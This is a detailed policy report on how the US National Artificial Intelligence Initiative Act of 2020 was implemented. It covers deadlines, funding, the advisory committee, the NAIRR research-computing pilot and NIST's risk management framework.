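# How the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 was implemented

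## What the Act ordered and by when

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act) commits the US federal government to a ten-year program of research, education and coordination in artificial intelligence, called the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative (the Initiative). It became law on 1 January 2021 as Division E of the annual defense authorization act, Public Law 116-283. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads the Initiative. Three other agencies do much of the work: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce; and the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories.

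### From an executive order to a statute

Congress built on an existing committee and executive order. In May 2018 the first Trump administration set up the Select Committee on AI, a body of senior agency officials. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the "American AI Initiative" and made the Select Committee responsible for coordinating it. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the order's text in the Federal Register, lists objectives that recur in the Act: sustained research investment, wider access to federal data and computing, technical standards, and training for workers. The order required agencies to treat AI as a research priority when they drew up their budgets, and gave NIST 180 days to plan the government's role in AI standards. But it provided no funding, and any later President could have revoked it.

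The Act began as a House bill, H.R. 6216. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced it on 12 March 2020 with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, and four other members. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), opened with nine findings, including that the government "lacks clear understanding of the capabilities of artificial intelligence", that researchers had too little access to good datasets and computing power, and that there were no adequate standards or benchmarks for judging AI systems.

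The final law omitted the bill's findings and changed several provisions. It replaced the bill's request for a Government Accountability Office report on computing needs with a task force to plan a shared National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The Act's definition of "agency head" covers the Department of Defense, which the bill's definition left out. The Act also added a center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

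Congress passed the revised version of H.R. 6216 as part of the annual defense bill, which often picks up unrelated measures. President Trump vetoed that bill on 23 December 2020 for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, including the renaming of military bases and the lack of a repeal of the legal shield for online platforms. The House voted to override the veto on 28 December and the Senate did so on 1 January 2021, the date from which the Act's deadlines count.

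*Artificial Intelligence* (Harris 2021), a background report for the Congressional Research Service, described the Act as codifying the American AI Initiative. On 5 January 2021, four days after enactment, the administration broadened the Select Committee's scope and membership and rechartered it as the interagency committee that the Act requires.

### Four purposes, and no rules for companies

The Act gives the Initiative four purposes: to keep the United States in the lead in AI research and development; to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, in government and in business; to prepare the workforce for AI across the economy; and to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies so that each learns from the others. Instead of the coordination purpose, H.R. 6216 included the aim of maximizing the benefits of AI "for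 all American people", which the final text omits.

The Act does not regulate AI companies. Nearly every requirement in the enacted text, U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), applies to a federal official or body. The Act does not require developers to get a license or conduct safety tests, and it sets no penalties for them. It required NIST to write a risk management framework, but made the framework voluntary and barred NIST from using it to require particular products or services. Companies can serve as advisers, join research partnerships and submit comments, and they take on obligations only if they accept a grant or contract. On contested matters such as police use of facial recognition, Congress asked only for advice, from a subcommittee of the new National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts.

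### Mandates and deadlines

The table gives the main mandates. The Act states most deadlines as intervals after enactment, which appear here as calendar dates.

| Mandate | Section | Responsible body | Statutory deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Office, to support the committees and act as contact point | 5102 | Director of OSTP | None |
| Strategic plan for AI, with goals and metrics | 5103(d) | Interagency committee | 1 January 2023; update at least every 3 years |
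| Yearly budget report to Congress | 5103(e) | Interagency committee | 90 days after each President's budget request, from fiscal year 2022 |
| NAIAC reports to the President and Congress | 5104 | NAIAC, whose members the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 1 January 2022; then at least every 3 years |
| Study of AI's effect on the workforce | 5105 | NSF (contract); National Academies (study) | Contract by 1 April 2021; report by 1 January 2023 |
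| NAIRR Task Force | 5106 | NSF with OSTP | Members by 1 May 2021; interim report within 12 months of the last appointment; final report within 6 months after that |
| AI research institutes | 5201 | NSF; other agencies may also fund them | None |
| Voluntary AI risk management framework | 5301 | NIST | 1 January 2023; periodic updates |
| Guidance on data sharing and on documenting datasets | 5301 | NIST | 1 January 2022 |
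| Center for Artificial Intelligence | 5303 | NOAA | None |
| AI research and education grants | 5401 | NSF | None |
| AI research program across the department | 5501 | Secretary of Energy | None |

Almost all of the Act's deadlines are for documents. Most of the bodies and programs have none, which makes it hard to call them late. NAIAC's first report was due within a year, yet the Secretary of Commerce had no deadline for creating the committee. The NIST director had two years to "work to develop" the framework, but no explicit duty to publish it by then. The Act sets no consequence for missing a deadline, so pressure to comply has to come from Congress, through hearings, audits and control of budgets.

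### Authorized sums and actual money

Congress funds programs in two steps. An authorization permits a program and usually suggests a sum for it. Agencies can spend money only once Congress provides it in an appropriation, which is a separate law written by different committees. Appropriators may provide less than the authorized sum, or nothing.

The Act is an authorization. These are its sums for the three main agencies, as they stand in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) and, for NIST, in the enacted text:

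| Fiscal year | NSF | NIST | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $868.00 million | $64.00 million | $200.00 million |
| 2022 | $911.40 million | $70.40 million | $214.00 million |
| 2023 | $956.97 million | $77.44 million | $228.98 million |
| 2024 | $1,004.82 million | $85.18 million | $245.00 million |
| 2025 | $1,055.06 million | $93.70 million | $262.16 million |
| Total | $4,796.25 million | $390.72 million | $1,150.14 million |

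The figures grow by about 5 percent each year for NSF, 10 percent for NIST and 7 percent for the Energy Department. With $10 million for the NOAA center, the total is about $6.35 billion over five years, three-quarters of it for NSF.

These numbers are weaker than they look. Congress enacted the main appropriations for fiscal year 2021 on 27 December 2020, five days before the Act became law, so the amounts in the first row came too late to guide that year's regular spending decisions. The title of the Act that sets up the Initiative Office, the interagency committee, NAIAC and the NAIRR Task Force also authorizes no sum. OSTP has to estimate the office's cost each year and agree with the participating agencies on what each will contribute. Under the Act, other agencies are also expected to lend the office staff.

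For NSF, actual funding can be compared roughly with the sums authorized. The agency's web page on AI, *Super Intelligence*, gives its investment as "over $700 million each year". (The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which NSF is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications.) Seven hundred million dollars is about four-fifths of the sum authorized for 2021 and two-thirds of the sum for 2025. This suggests a shortfall, but the figure is a rounded minimum that isn't tied to a particular year, and it may cover work outside the section of the Act that contains the authorization. An exact comparison would have to start from the agency's budget documents, such as NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), which includes a table of its current authorizations.

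The gap between authorized and actual funding is harder to establish for NIST and the Energy Department. The yearly budget report that the Act requires is of limited help, because Congress asked for spending by department, not for a comparison with the authorized sums. The report might not list NIST's share separately from the Commerce Department's total.

### The AI research institutes

The institutes are the most visible of the Act's smaller mandates, and they predate it. NSF announced the program in 2019 and made the first awards in 2020. As Harris noted, it did so jointly with the Department of Agriculture's research institute and parts of the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation. The Act gave the program a statutory basis and set conditions for it. Each institute must focus either on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a problem that cuts across sectors, such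 as trustworthiness. Those that focus on a sector must also study the ethical, social, safety and security implications of AI there. Public and private organizations must take part together, and every recipient must be based in the United States. Awards run for five years and can be renewed after a merit review.

NSF and its partners had funded 27 institutes by September 2024:

| Year | New institutes | Approximate value |
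|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | $140 million |
| 2021 | 11 | $220 million |
| 2023 | 7 | $140 million |
| 2024 | 2 | $40 million |

The two 2024 institutes, both in astronomy, received part of their money from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. All the institutes receive up to $20 million each over five years, and their subjects range from the foundations of machine learning to agriculture and cyber defense.

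The program was still running in the autumn of 2026, when NSF listed the institutes first among its specific AI programs. The initial terms of 18 of the 27 institutes ran out in 2025 (the 2020 group) and 2026 (the 2021 group). The Act does not guarantee their renewal. It sets no separate sum for the institutes and makes the whole program subject to available appropriations.

### The workforce study

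Congress wanted an independent study of AI's effect on American jobs completed by 1 January 2023. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, came out about two years late. It is dated 2025, but a newsletter issue about the new report, The Job's *Rapid Responses to AI*, also covered President-elect Trump's choice of labor secretary, which places the release in late 2024.

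The one benefit of the delay was that the study could cover the use of generative AI at work. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a study that met the deadline would have had almost nothing to report on the subject. The National Academies began their description of the published study with these systems, which produce text and images. According to The Job, the committee mainly advised the country to build the capacity to detect changes in the labor market quickly and respond to them, since nobody could precisely forecast their scope or timing. But during the two years in which these tools spread, Congress did not have the findings it had asked for.

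### The NOAA center and the Energy Department program

NOAA published an AI strategy in February 2020, before H.R. 6216 was introduced. The Act directed the agency to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence that would coordinate AI work across NOAA, train staff, keep a central repository of AI applications and prepare NOAA's data for use in AI. It authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2021 only, and Congress had already settled that year's regular appropriations. In May 2021, Harris listed the center among the Act's directions but did not record whether NOAA had opened it. The center's later status is best treated as unknown, not as evidence that NOAA failed to act.

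The Energy Department's mandate is larger and vaguer. The Secretary must run a research program across the department's offices, from basic science to nuclear energy, on topics such as large-scale simulation, specialized computing hardware and the reliability of AI systems. The department must also open its high-performance computers to the work and align its AI risk policies with NIST's framework. It already had an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office by the time Harris wrote. The mandate includes no dated product to check, and the one report the section requires is about whether applicants for research funds should have to submit a statement on ethics or risk. An outsider therefore cannot easily separate the program Congress ordered from AI research the department would have done anyway.

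### The 2031 sunset

The Act's chapter was still in the United States Code (2024), but its funding authorizations ended with fiscal year 2025, on 30 September 2025. Congress can still appropriate money for the same work, though it no longer has an agreed target amount. The Initiative terminates on 1 January 2031, ten years after enactment, unless Congress extends it. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would amend the Act. The sunset clause names only the Initiative. NIST's duties on AI standards and the risk framework are in the agency's founding act, which sets no end date for them.

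## The White House office and its two committees

The Act relies on three bodies to run the Initiative. The Initiative Office, inside OSTP, handles daily coordination, the Select Committee on AI brings together senior agency officials, and NAIAC provides outside advice. Congress has not abolished any of them, but by December 2026 there was little public evidence that the office or NAIAC was doing any work, and the Select Committee was delivering its required plan and reports to Congress late or not at all.

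### The Initiative Office

OSTP's director created the office in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*. Its founding director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist and already the deputy US chief technology officer. The office was to support the two committees, act as the contact point for federal AI work, conduct public outreach, and help agencies use the results of Initiative research.

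The Act provides for a director and for "detailees," who work at the White House temporarily while remaining employees of other agencies. This arrangement let OSTP open the office within three weeks of the Act's passage, without waiting for an appropriation. It also made the office dependent on other agencies for staff. If the detailees leave and their agencies send no replacements, the office can empty without anyone deciding to close it.

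Parker left in 2022. OSTP named Mark Latonero deputy director in February 2023 (Cooper, 2023, *OSTP Names Mark Latonero National AI Initiative Office Deputy Director*). It is unclear who ran the office between those dates or how long the director's post stayed vacant.

NAIAC made the clearest comment on the office's resources in January 2025, when it urged the incoming administration to "fully staff and resource" the office and to fill other senior AI posts (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*, 2025). NAIAC had been advising the office for almost three years and was in a good position to judge. Its advice implies that the office was short of people or money at the end of the Biden administration, though not by how much.

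An earlier study suggests that the shortage went beyond one office. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, searched more than 200 agencies for evidence of compliance with each requirement in three sets of federal AI mandates. The researchers could publicly verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies examined, 88 percent had not produced a required plan identifying their legal powers to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory of their own AI systems. The researchers saw these results as evidence of "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap", both inside the agencies and nationally.

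The study bears on the Act only indirectly, because it examined a different law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, and two executive orders, including the 2019 order that the Act built on. It therefore covers part of what the White House was supposed to coordinate while the Initiative Office was in place. Agencies may have met requirements that nobody outside government could verify, so the 40 percent figure is best read as a measure of what they disclosed. Ho was also a member of NAIAC at the time, so the study and the committee's later call for more staff are not entirely independent.

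### Does the office still function?

There are few public traces of the office after 2024. Its name was in the full title of the government's yearly report on AI research spending, NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), published on 27 November 2024. (NITRD is the program that coordinates federal research on computing and networks.) The next edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), is dated May 2026. The office is missing from its title and from its long list of abbreviations, though the list still has an entry for the Act.

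The office is also hard to find online. In early December 2026, the White House page for OSTP linked to the agency's director and two science councils, but not to the Initiative Office. Under President Biden, NAIAC's page was on the government's AI website. By October 2026, that site's home page was titled *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, and its menu listed the action plan, education and a student competition, but not the office or NAIAC. There is no clear public sign that the office had a director in 2026.

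In September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the official switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". That change doesn't explain these gaps, because the budget report had dropped the office four months earlier and OSTP's page shows no renamed version of it.

The main evidence on the other side is *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a September 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It lists the Initiative Office among ten bodies with a role in federal AI work and describes it as having a director and staff on detail from other agencies. GAO based its descriptions on laws, charters, agency documents and websites. OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors but sent written comments. The report therefore describes how the office was supposed to be set up, and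 is weak evidence that anyone was working there.

The office exists in law, because the Act requires OSTP's director to have one and to appoint its head, and an executive order can't repeal that. A few officials on loan could also be supporting the Select Committee even though the office has no web page. But the office is also supposed to be where agencies and outsiders take questions about federal AI activities, and it is failing at that part of its job if they can't find it.

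Meanwhile the White House has continued to coordinate AI policy by other means. OSTP led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, which made 103 recommendations in July 2025. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of them and partly carried out another 54. Nine were in progress, and the remaining 33 were not publicly verifiable. Most of the evidence consisted of guidance, requests for comment and program announcements, so the progress is modest, but it suggests that the White House can get agencies to act on AI when it wants to. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, as the White House lead on AI. President Trump chose him to head a "Super Intelligence Force", a role outside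 the structure that Congress designed.

### The Select Committee on AI

The first Trump administration assigned the role of the Act's interagency committee to its existing Select Committee. OSTP's director is one co-chair, and the other position rotates each year among the Commerce Department, NSF and the Energy Department. The committee advises the White House on research priorities and is meant to keep agencies informed of each other's AI work.

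Two lower-level groups do much of the detailed work, and both also predate the Act. GAO describes a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, formed in 2016, as the Select Committee's "operations and implementation arm". A working group set up in 2018 coordinates AI research across 32 participating agencies. Because these bodies already existed, the Act's committee was ready within days of enactment. This also makes the Act's contribution hard to isolate, since agencies were coordinating their AI research before 2021 and would probably have carried on without a statute.

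What the Act clearly added was a duty to report to Congress, through a strategic plan and a yearly account of spending. These are the results that can be dated:

| Document | Due | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | 1 January 2023 | May 2023 | Over 4 months |
| Next update of the plan | January or May 2026 | No sign of publication | At least 6 months so far |
| Budget report for fiscal year 2025 | 9 June 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Over 5 months |
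| Budget report for fiscal year 2026 | 31 July 2025 | May 2026 | At least 9 months |

The next update was due either by 1 January 2026, three years after the original deadline, or in May 2026, three years after actual publication.

### The missing update of the strategic plan

In 2023, the government revised a plan it had first written in 2016 and updated in 2019. The revised plan sets nine priorities for federal AI research. A progress report followed in July 2024, and Executive Gov (2024) described it as a summary of agencies' work from 2020 to 2024, with examples under each priority. Congress had asked for goals and metrics. Examples show that agencies were active in an area, but readers can't use them to judge how far the work has come or whether it is on schedule.

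The second Trump administration soon began a new version of the strategic plan. In April 2025 NSF published a request for comments on a "2025" plan, a title that suggests the government expected to finish it that year. In July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended publishing a new strategic plan, with OSTP in the lead.

No such plan appears to have come out by early December 2026. In January the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing with OSTP's director, mentioned the recommendation and the request for comments but no finished document. The budget report of May 2026 ties federal AI research to the Action Plan and its priorities. OSTP's ten most recent news items, from late May to the end of October, don't include a strategic plan for AI, though they do include a report on American science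 and more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, an effort to apply AI to scientific research. A plan could have been released without publicity, but the government would have little reason to do that after asking the public for comments.

The administration evidently regarded the Action Plan and the updated research plan as separate documents, since the Action Plan lists the research plan as something the government still had to write. The Action Plan covers some of the same ground, including research on interpretability, which means understanding how AI systems work internally. But most of it concerns other matters, such as permits for data centers and exports of American technology.

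### The yearly budget reports

The government combines the Select Committee's budget report with a report on computing research that a 1991 law on supercomputers already required. The combined report gives spending by agency and research area for a past year, the current year and the requested year. Since the edition for fiscal year 2022, it has also covered the AI research institutes, according to NITRD's page on AI spending.

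Lateness matters more for the budget report than for the strategic plan, because the Act's 90-day limit would give Congress the figures while appropriators were still working on that year's budget. President Trump submitted the 2026 budget on 2 May 2025, but the matching report did not appear until May 2026, when fiscal year 2026 was more than half over. It could serve as a record of spending, but it was too late to help Congress decide how much to provide. A report on the 2027 budget does not seem to have appeared, although that fiscal year began on 1 October 2026.

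The 2026 edition puts the request for AI research at $2.8 billion, out of $7.8 billion for all computing and networking research. The previous year's figure was $3.1 billion. Executive Gov reported that $1.9 billion of that was for work mainly about AI and $1.2 billion was for projects in which AI was a secondary part. The two totals may not cover the same agencies and types of project, so the difference of about a tenth may not be a cut. Both are also requests, which Congress can change.

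The 2026 edition shows small signs of inattention too. It dates the Act to 2021 and cites title 14 of the United States Code, which deals with the Coast Guard, instead of title 15, which contains the Act.

### NAIAC's late start

Sources give different start dates for NAIAC because they use different events. The Commerce Department announced the committee and asked for nominations in September 2021. NIST, which provides its administrative support, created a web page for it that month. GAO dates its establishment to April 2022, when the first members' terms began. The committee first met on 4 May 2022.

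By then its first report, due on 1 January 2022, was four months overdue. The "Year 1" report came out in May 2023, 16 months late. NAIAC took about 12 months from its first meeting to produce the report, as long as Congress had allowed for the entire process, so most of the delay arose before the committee first met.

NAIAC's former page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists 25 members whose terms started in April 2022. Many came from companies with a direct interest in federal AI policy, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the AI developer Anthropic. Others were university researchers, and one represented the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions. The committee met twice in 2022, ten times in 2023, and ten more times by early September 2024.

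### What the committee advised

In the autumn of 2023, NAIAC called for a system for reporting harmful incidents involving AI, changes in how the government buys AI, and a national campaign on AI literacy. It also wanted NIST's risk management framework applied in a way that respects people's rights. In December 2023 it advised on how to set up the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had just announced at NIST. The committee also published statements without formal recommendations, including one on AI and existential risk.

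In 2024, NAIAC made several proposals about the government's own use of AI. Agencies have to publish inventories of their AI systems, with some exceptions. NAIAC wanted to narrow two of those exceptions, one for sensitive law enforcement uses and the other for common commercial products. It also recommended that agencies publish their policies for high-risk AI and summary reports on how they use it.

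Under the Act, a separate NAIAC subcommittee was to advise on law enforcement, covering bias, data security, the suitability of AI for police and security work, and the legal standards needed to protect privacy and civil rights. Ten members began terms in April 2023, more than two years after enactment. They included an assistant chief of the Miami police, the head of AI at the data company Palantir and a deputy director at the American Civil Liberties Union. The subcommittee produced a first-year report and a roadmap for further work. All ten terms ended in March 2026.

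NAIAC's last major action that is easy to trace came on 28 January 2025, eight days into the second Trump administration. The members approved a draft report with ten priorities for the new President:

- the workforce
- public awareness and literacy
- education
- science
- health
- AI in government
- small businesses, entrepreneurs and nonprofits
- governance
- AI for the American people
- law enforcement

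The committee listed its request to staff the Initiative Office under AI in government. Under governance, it asked for more money for NIST and the AI Safety Institute to test AI systems, according to Akin Gump. It also presented the report as the start of a conversation with the administration's AI leaders. Some later policies, such as the Labor Department's work on AI literacy, overlap with the committee's recommendations. But literacy was already a common theme in AI policy, so the overlap is poor evidence that the committee influenced them.

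### A committee in law only

Almost all the original members' terms ended in April 2025. Four people had joined in September 2024 for terms that run until September 2027, including Aneesh Chopra, the first US chief technology officer under President Obama. Unless the Commerce Department has made new appointments, NAIAC has had at most four members since the spring of 2025. Outsiders can't easily check this, because NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, gives no names and tells readers to request the current list by email. It also states that no meetings are scheduled, and there is no clear public record of one since the January 2025 vote.

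NAIAC could still be revived. NIST's page still invites nominations, and NIST has added that members may be asked for advice on topics in the AI Action Plan. But the Act requires NAIAC to report at least every three years. Counting from the first report, the next was due in May 2026, and it is doubtful whether a draft approved 16 months earlier would satisfy that requirement.

This can happen even to a committee that Congress created, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* describes the wider pattern. The administration eliminated about 160 federal advisory committees in 2025, far more than in any earlier year on record. It could not eliminate all the rest, because Congress had created more than 580 of the government's boards and agencies cannot end many of those on their own. But many of the surviving committees stopped meeting or ran out of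 members, and the Department of Homeland Security removed everyone from about a dozen.

The article doesn't mention NAIAC, but the same could happen to it under the Act. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, and NIST provides the support they need to meet. If the Secretary lets terms expire and nobody schedules a meeting, the committee stops working without any change to the statute, and no official has to announce a decision or defend it to Congress.

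NAIAC's continued legal existence has some practical value. Glen Staszewski, a law professor at Michigan State University, told Bloomberg Law that rebuilding the terminated committees would take "lots of time and effort", partly because federal law sets a demanding process for creating new ones. Because NAIAC already has its legal mandate, a Commerce secretary who wanted its advice would mainly need to appoint members and call a meeting.

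## The research computing plan and the NIST risk framework

The NAIRR Task Force and NIST each produced the main document that the Act required, no more than about two months late. The task force's plan called for $2.6 billion, which Congress did not provide, so NSF has built a much smaller version from existing computers and company contributions. NIST's framework cost nothing to adopt. State legislators have written it into law, but there is little evidence of what organizations do differently when they say they follow it.

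### A task force to write a plan

The Act required NSF to set up a task force that would investigate whether a shared research resource, the NAIRR, was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for it. The Act did not create the NAIRR itself. The task force was free to advise against the idea, and it had to dissolve 90 days after its final report, so it could not carry out its own plan.

Under the United States Code, the co-chairs, from OSTP and NSF, chose the 12 members from among technical experts. Four had to come from the interagency committee (including the co-chairs themselves), four from universities and four from private organizations. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) named the first members:

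| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Government | Lynne Parker (OSTP), Erwin Gianchandani (NSF), Frederick Streitz (Energy Department), Elham Tabassi (NIST) |
| Universities | Julia Lane (New York University), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Michael Norman (UC San Diego), Dan Stanzione (University of Texas at Austin) |
| Private organizations | Daniela Braga (DefinedCrowd), Mark Dean (retired, formerly of IBM and the University of Tennessee), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI), Andrew Moore (Google) |

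Both co-chairs changed before the work was finished. Manish Parashar replaced Gianchandani in October 2021, and Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of the Initiative Office replaced Parker in August 2022.

| Step | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint members | 1 May 2021 | Announced 10 June 2021 |
| Interim report | About 10 June 2022 | 25 May 2022 |
| Final report | About 25 November 2022 | 24 January 2023 |

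The late start also pushed back the later deadlines. The interim report met its new deadline, but the final report was two months late. The White House's *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) announced the interim report and invited public comments until 30 June, which left the task force less than five months to turn them into a detailed plan.

### What the task force proposed

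The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), concluded that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable. The task force proposed a single website where researchers and students could apply for time on many machines run by universities, national laboratories and cloud companies, and could also find datasets, software and training. One part of the NAIRR would serve open research, and a second, more secure part would hold sensitive data, such as medical records.

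The task force considered having one agency run everything, but expected that agency to neglect researchers whose work fell outside its own mission. It therefore divided the responsibilities:

- NSF would be the administrative home. This was a majority recommendation, not a unanimous one.
- A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy, with the director of the Initiative Office in the chair.
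- An organization outside government, the "Operating Entity", would handle daily operations, with advice from users and from boards on science, technology and ethics.
- Several agencies would pay for the computers and data, and an independent evaluator would check the results.

The steering committee was a weak point in hindsight, because it relied on leadership from an office that has since left few public traces.

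The budget covered six years:

| Year | Computing, data and other resources | Operating Entity | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375 million | $70 million | $5 million | $450 million |
| 2 to 6, each | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| Six-year total | $2.25 billion | $370 million | $30 million | $2.65 billion |

The task force estimated the total at about $2.6 billion. It started from one agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021, then raised that figure because researchers had requested more computing time than was available. Meeting that demand would have cost over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53 million per 1,000 users. The task force then assumed that all federally funded AI researchers would use the NAIRR to some extent, and that they would need about as much computing on average as typical users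 of existing machines.

The second assumption looks doubtful. The computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, or increasing more than fivefold each year, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Most academics don't need to train models of that size, but a budget based on past use of scientific computers was likely to buy less and less of what AI researchers wanted.

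The task force set a goal of 48 to 60 million node-hours for the first stage of operation. Each node would be a computer with four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. That capacity would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each, or give 25,000 people the same allowance and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Capacity would triple after the first stage.

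### The pilot

The task force also suggested a pilot. NSF would quickly offer time on existing machines, then wind the pilot down once the full NAIRR was running in its second year. The task force meant the pilot as a stopgap, but it became the whole program. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, and it opened in January 2024. Congress had still appropriated nothing for the NAIRR that April, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024), a presentation for NSF. More than a year later, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) still listed the NAIRR among programs that Congress had not fully authorized or funded.

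NSF therefore used existing agency resources and services contributed by companies. DeBlanc-Knowles, by then at NSF, explained this approach to Congress, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The first computers available included Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, two systems in Texas, and others in Illinois, in Pittsburgh and at Argonne National Laboratory. NSF lists a $30 million commitment from the chipmaker NVIDIA, $24 million of it in computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Smaller offers included up to $1.25 million in credits and accounts from OpenAI, and access to Anthropic's Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change. The companies mostly contributed services rather than cash, so the dollar values depend on the prices they charge.

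In its first 18 months, the pilot served over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states. By September 2026 it had served about 900, in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF counted over 800 research projects that month, and its page on the NAIRR also mentions 6,000 students. These totals don't measure how much computing each team received or whether it was enough.

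The best estimate of the pilot's computing power comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It put the capacity of the initial systems at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time. Meta alone planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. The Summit supercomputer provided 87.5 percent of the pilot's capacity, and its operators were due to shut it down in October 2024.

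Most of these machines were also busy with other work. CSET calculated that AI projects had a total of about 3.3 million GPU or node hours, 5 to 7 percent of the task force's goal for the first stage. The comparison is rough because the machines differ and CSET did not count systems that joined later, but the shortfall is too large for these factors to explain. All the allocated time would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

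### The operations center

The second Trump administration kept the program. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for a "lean and sustainable" operation that could connect more researchers to computing. NSF opened a competition to run the program that September. A year later, it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 and was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

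The new center is the nearest thing to the Operating Entity in the 2023 plan, but it has a narrower job, and its award is about a ninth of the $310 million that the task force budgeted for that body's first five years. The center will build a national portal, coordinate the organizations that supply resources, train users and take over suitable functions from the pilot. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which sets the terms of the competition, bars the center from using the award to buy or run the computers that researchers will use, or to hold competitions for funding them. The award therefore covers none of the $375 million a year that the task force wanted for resources. That computing still has to come from other federal budgets and from companies.

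Two members of the task force came from the universities that now run the center, and one of them, Stanzione, directs the Texas partner. People who know the original plan well are therefore helping to run its much smaller successor. This overlap isn't evidence of favoritism, since NSF held an open competition more than two years after the task force dissolved, and few American institutions have comparable experience.

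NSF has also replaced the task force's stated goal to "increase diversity of talent" with one to expand the AI workforce and train the next generation of researchers and educators.

The task force planned for an operator to be at work within a year of the report and for the system to reach full capacity by the fourth year. Instead, choosing an operator took more than three and a half years. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* described the center as still defining how a permanent resource will work. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law, was still pending when the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee described it in January 2026.

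The Action Plan also proposed widening access through a financial market where startups and academics could buy computing time without long contracts. The Wilson Center found no such federal market by late August 2026.

Academic researchers clearly need more computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher had access to about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

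### What NIST had to write

NIST's assignment was more specific than the task force's, and it needed no further decision from Congress to take effect. The table compares what the Act requires the framework to contain, as set out in the U.S. Code, with the first edition of the AI RMF.

| Required by the Act | In the 2023 framework |
|---|---|
| Standards, guidelines and procedures for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks | Four functions, divided into 72 desired outcomes; suggested methods are in a separate playbook |
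| Common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with definitions |
| Case studies of the framework in use | None in the document itself |
| Alignment with international standards, where appropriate, and use of voluntary standards and industry practice | Definitions that draw on work by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the OECD |
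| No requirement to use specific products or services | No such requirement |

The missing case studies are the clearest gap. Most of the 72 outcomes are very general, so examples would have helped readers, although NIST could hardly have described organizations using a framework that didn't exist yet.

The Act also required NIST to consult researchers, companies, civil society groups and other levels of government. NIST asked for information in July 2021 and published a concept paper that December, followed by full drafts in March and August 2022. It received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations.

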